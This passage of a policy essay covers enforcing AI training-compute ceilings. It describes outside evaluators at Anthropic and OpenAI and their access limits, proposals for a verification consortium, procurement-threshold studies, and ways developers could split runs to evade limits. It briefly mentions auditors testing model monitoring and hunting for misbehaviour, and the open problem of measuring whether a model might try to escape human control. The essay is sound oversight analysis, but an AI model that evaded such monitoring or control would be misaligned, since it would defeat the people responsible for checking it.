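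METR's position is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk. METR may dispute a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

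If the restriction on architecture covers the number of parameters, an auditor checking a compute ceiling could still add up chip time but could not compare the total with the size of the model. The restriction on customer data would make it harder to confirm that compute reported as customer use had served customers.

Anthropic is planning three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third. An auditor who needs the company's permission to publish cannot be relied on to report a breach, so only the second and third tiers would be suitable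 for checking compliance with a commitment limit.

METR had already separately investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and reviewed internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

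This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can examine a developer's compute and draw conclusions without publishing the figures, but other people can't check those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable for a public report, but it would not justify withholding the same evidence from an approver who was bound to keep it secret.

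METR and Anthropic may also have disagreed about whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had required outside approval, they could have disagreed about whether Anthropic needed to seek it. A commitment limit based on capability should therefore specify who decides whether a model has reached it.

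### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give its four assessors narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, test its monitoring. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

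Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access to OpenAI under "scoped rules". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training results and query unfinished versions of a model, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

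Conversations with staff are also restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to employees helps "you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

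These terms may suit a study of one model's behaviour, but they would not be enough to enforce a ceiling. An auditor who can examine only one agreed run can measure its size, but can't tell whether the company is carrying out another elsewhere. Only broad access to chip records and staff would show that.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Likewise, if an auditor arrived just before release, a run could already be over by the time they discovered it had exceeded its ceiling.

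Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a run used less than 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but not that it carried less than a 1 percent risk. This is another reason to base the ceiling on compute and leave judgements about risk to the approver.

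### CAISI and a verification consortium

Both companies chose their own assessors, and either could end a voluntary programme. A legal limit would need a public body that could do at least some of the checking itself. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and has previously called for the centre to have 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute has suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies and give the centre a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. It considers this independence more important than the size of the budget.

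METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of the work involved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for just over 11 weeks, with about 15 interviews. That comes to some 28 person-weeks. A regulator doing four such studies a year at each of five developers would need about 12 people. Reviewing applications would take more people, but 184 staff should be enough if CAISI could hire people with the right expertise. The delay may be a bigger problem than the headcount, because a developer would not want to leave its chips idle for 11 weeks. Auditors already inside the company could probably answer sooner.

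IFP argues that no organisation is responsible for making verification technology ready in time. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide what auditors need to be able to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre. It would also arrange access to hardware for testing, since one rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

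One of IFP's better ideas is a contest that would test verification technology against people trying to defeat it, as a real developer or government might. Each team would get a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without the others noticing, or for proving that another team had broken one.

### Czech contracts just below a threshold

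Even an accurate count can be misleading if people change what they do to stay below a threshold. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let public officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. Above those values, officials had to hold an open competition. The limit for construction work was 20 million korunas.

They looked for bunching, a cluster of contracts just below the threshold. The method fits a smooth curve to the number of contracts at other values, then compares the curve's prediction near the threshold with the actual number. If the curve predicted 100 contracts worth 19 to 20 million korunas and there were 150, officials had probably adjusted the value of about 50 contracts to bring them into that range.

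Palguta and Pertold found substantial bunching of contracts below the new thresholds. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which could hide their owners. This makes it hard to believe that officials only wanted to avoid paperwork.

The Czech officials set a contract's anticipated value before they invited bids, much as a developer would forecast the size of a training run before it started. If a rule relied only on that forecast, developers could manipulate it in the same way. The regulator should also count the operations during the run, and require the developer to stop if it reaches the ceiling without approval.

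A regulator could not use the Czech method to detect manipulation by AI developers, because a handful of companies carry out too few large runs to produce a smooth curve. It would have to examine runs individually. It could require notice, but not approval, for any run above half the ceiling, so that auditors know which ones to examine.

A run just below the ceiling isn't necessarily suspicious. A developer that wanted to use 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP but used 1.9 × 10^27 has complied with the limit. The problem arises if the developer performs the remaining operations elsewhere.

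### Discretion in Italy and approval in Pakistan

Officials can also make good use of their freedom below a threshold. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works contracts just above and just below a value threshold, assuming they were otherwise similar. Contracts above the threshold required an open auction, while below it officials could more easily choose which firms to invite.

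When officials had more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the outcomes observable in the study did not get worse and may have improved. This may be because officials went back to firms that had done good work. The difference from the Czech results suggests that the effect of discretion depends on who has it and on what the rules let them hide.

A field experiment in Pakistan more directly tested the drawbacks of requiring approval. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat worked with the government of Punjab and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought ordinary goods such as office supplies, and government accountants had to approve the spending. The researchers gave some officers more autonomy from the accountants, some performance pay, and some both, and compared them with officers who had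 neither.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall but helped where the monitor did not cause delays. Where approvals were slow, the delays therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than the officers' own motives, which mattered more where approvals were prompt.

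The theory of delegation treats the burden of an approval step as a single number, but in Pakistan it differed from one district to the next under the same written rules. An AI regulator therefore cannot judge that burden without knowing how the approver behaves. It should publish how long its decisions take and how often it refuses or changes an application. If delays grew without any sign of better decisions, the government could hire more reviewers or raise the limit above which developers need approval.

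Like the hospital studies, the experiment provides little evidence about whether approval prevents disasters. A study of ordinary training runs could find that requiring approval caused only delay, even if the requirement would one day stop a catastrophic run.

### Closing the ways around a limit

A developer could try to split a training run among several legal entities. For example, its ceiling might be 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The parent company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a subsidiary continues the training with 0.7 × 10^27, and a joint venture in which the parent has a 40 percent stake adds 0.6 × 10^27 of reinforcement learning. Each entity stays below the ceiling, but training the finished model has used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

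The usual answer is aggregation, or adding up the activities of affiliated companies. If the rule covered only companies under common control, it would combine the parent and the subsidiary but might leave out the joint venture. The total would then be 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, still under the ceiling. A fixed ownership test also creates a new threshold, and developers could stay just below it by holding 49 percent of a partner instead of 51.

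A better rule would count all training of a model since the last approval, whoever did it, as well as work that a partner did for the developer's benefit. American bank regulators use a similar test for related borrowers. For AI, the developer would have to disclose where a model's starting version came from and who trained it.

| Way around the limit | Rule that answers it | What remains unsolved |
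|---|---|---|
| Dividing a run between affiliates | Add up all training of the same model across the group | Separate models that share the same discoveries |
| Moving work to a partner | Count work done for the developer's benefit | Informal cooperation between independent companies |
| Moving work abroad | Apply the limit to the whole group worldwide | Foreign developers with no business in the country |
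| Relabelling research as customer service | Match reported use to real customers and payments | Work that serves customers and research at once |
| Relabelling capabilities research as safety | Require publication of the results | Research that advances both |
| Leasing chips instead of buying them | Count long leases as investment | Many short rentals that the developer keeps renewing |

Payments are useful evidence against relabelling because outside customers normally pay for what they use. But a developer could charge a friendly company a nominal price and get the resulting data back, so auditors would have to check that prices were realistic.

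Applying the limit to a company's worldwide operations would stop it from avoiding the limit by moving a training run to a foreign subsidiary. The government could enforce this by barring domestic sales of any model the company trained in breach of the limit. That penalty would have little effect on a company that used the model only for its own research, so the law would also need other penalties, such as fines or the loss of access to chips.

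Nobody has a good rule for counting the compute behind knowledge that moves between projects. If three affiliates each trained a different model below the ceiling and shared what they learned, their fourth model could be much better than one would expect from its own training compute. Counting every earlier experiment would eventually use up any fixed ceiling, but if none were counted, a developer could gain by dividing its research among affiliates. A cap on the group's total research compute would help, but it would not cover discoveries that came from independent companies or from engineers who changed jobs.
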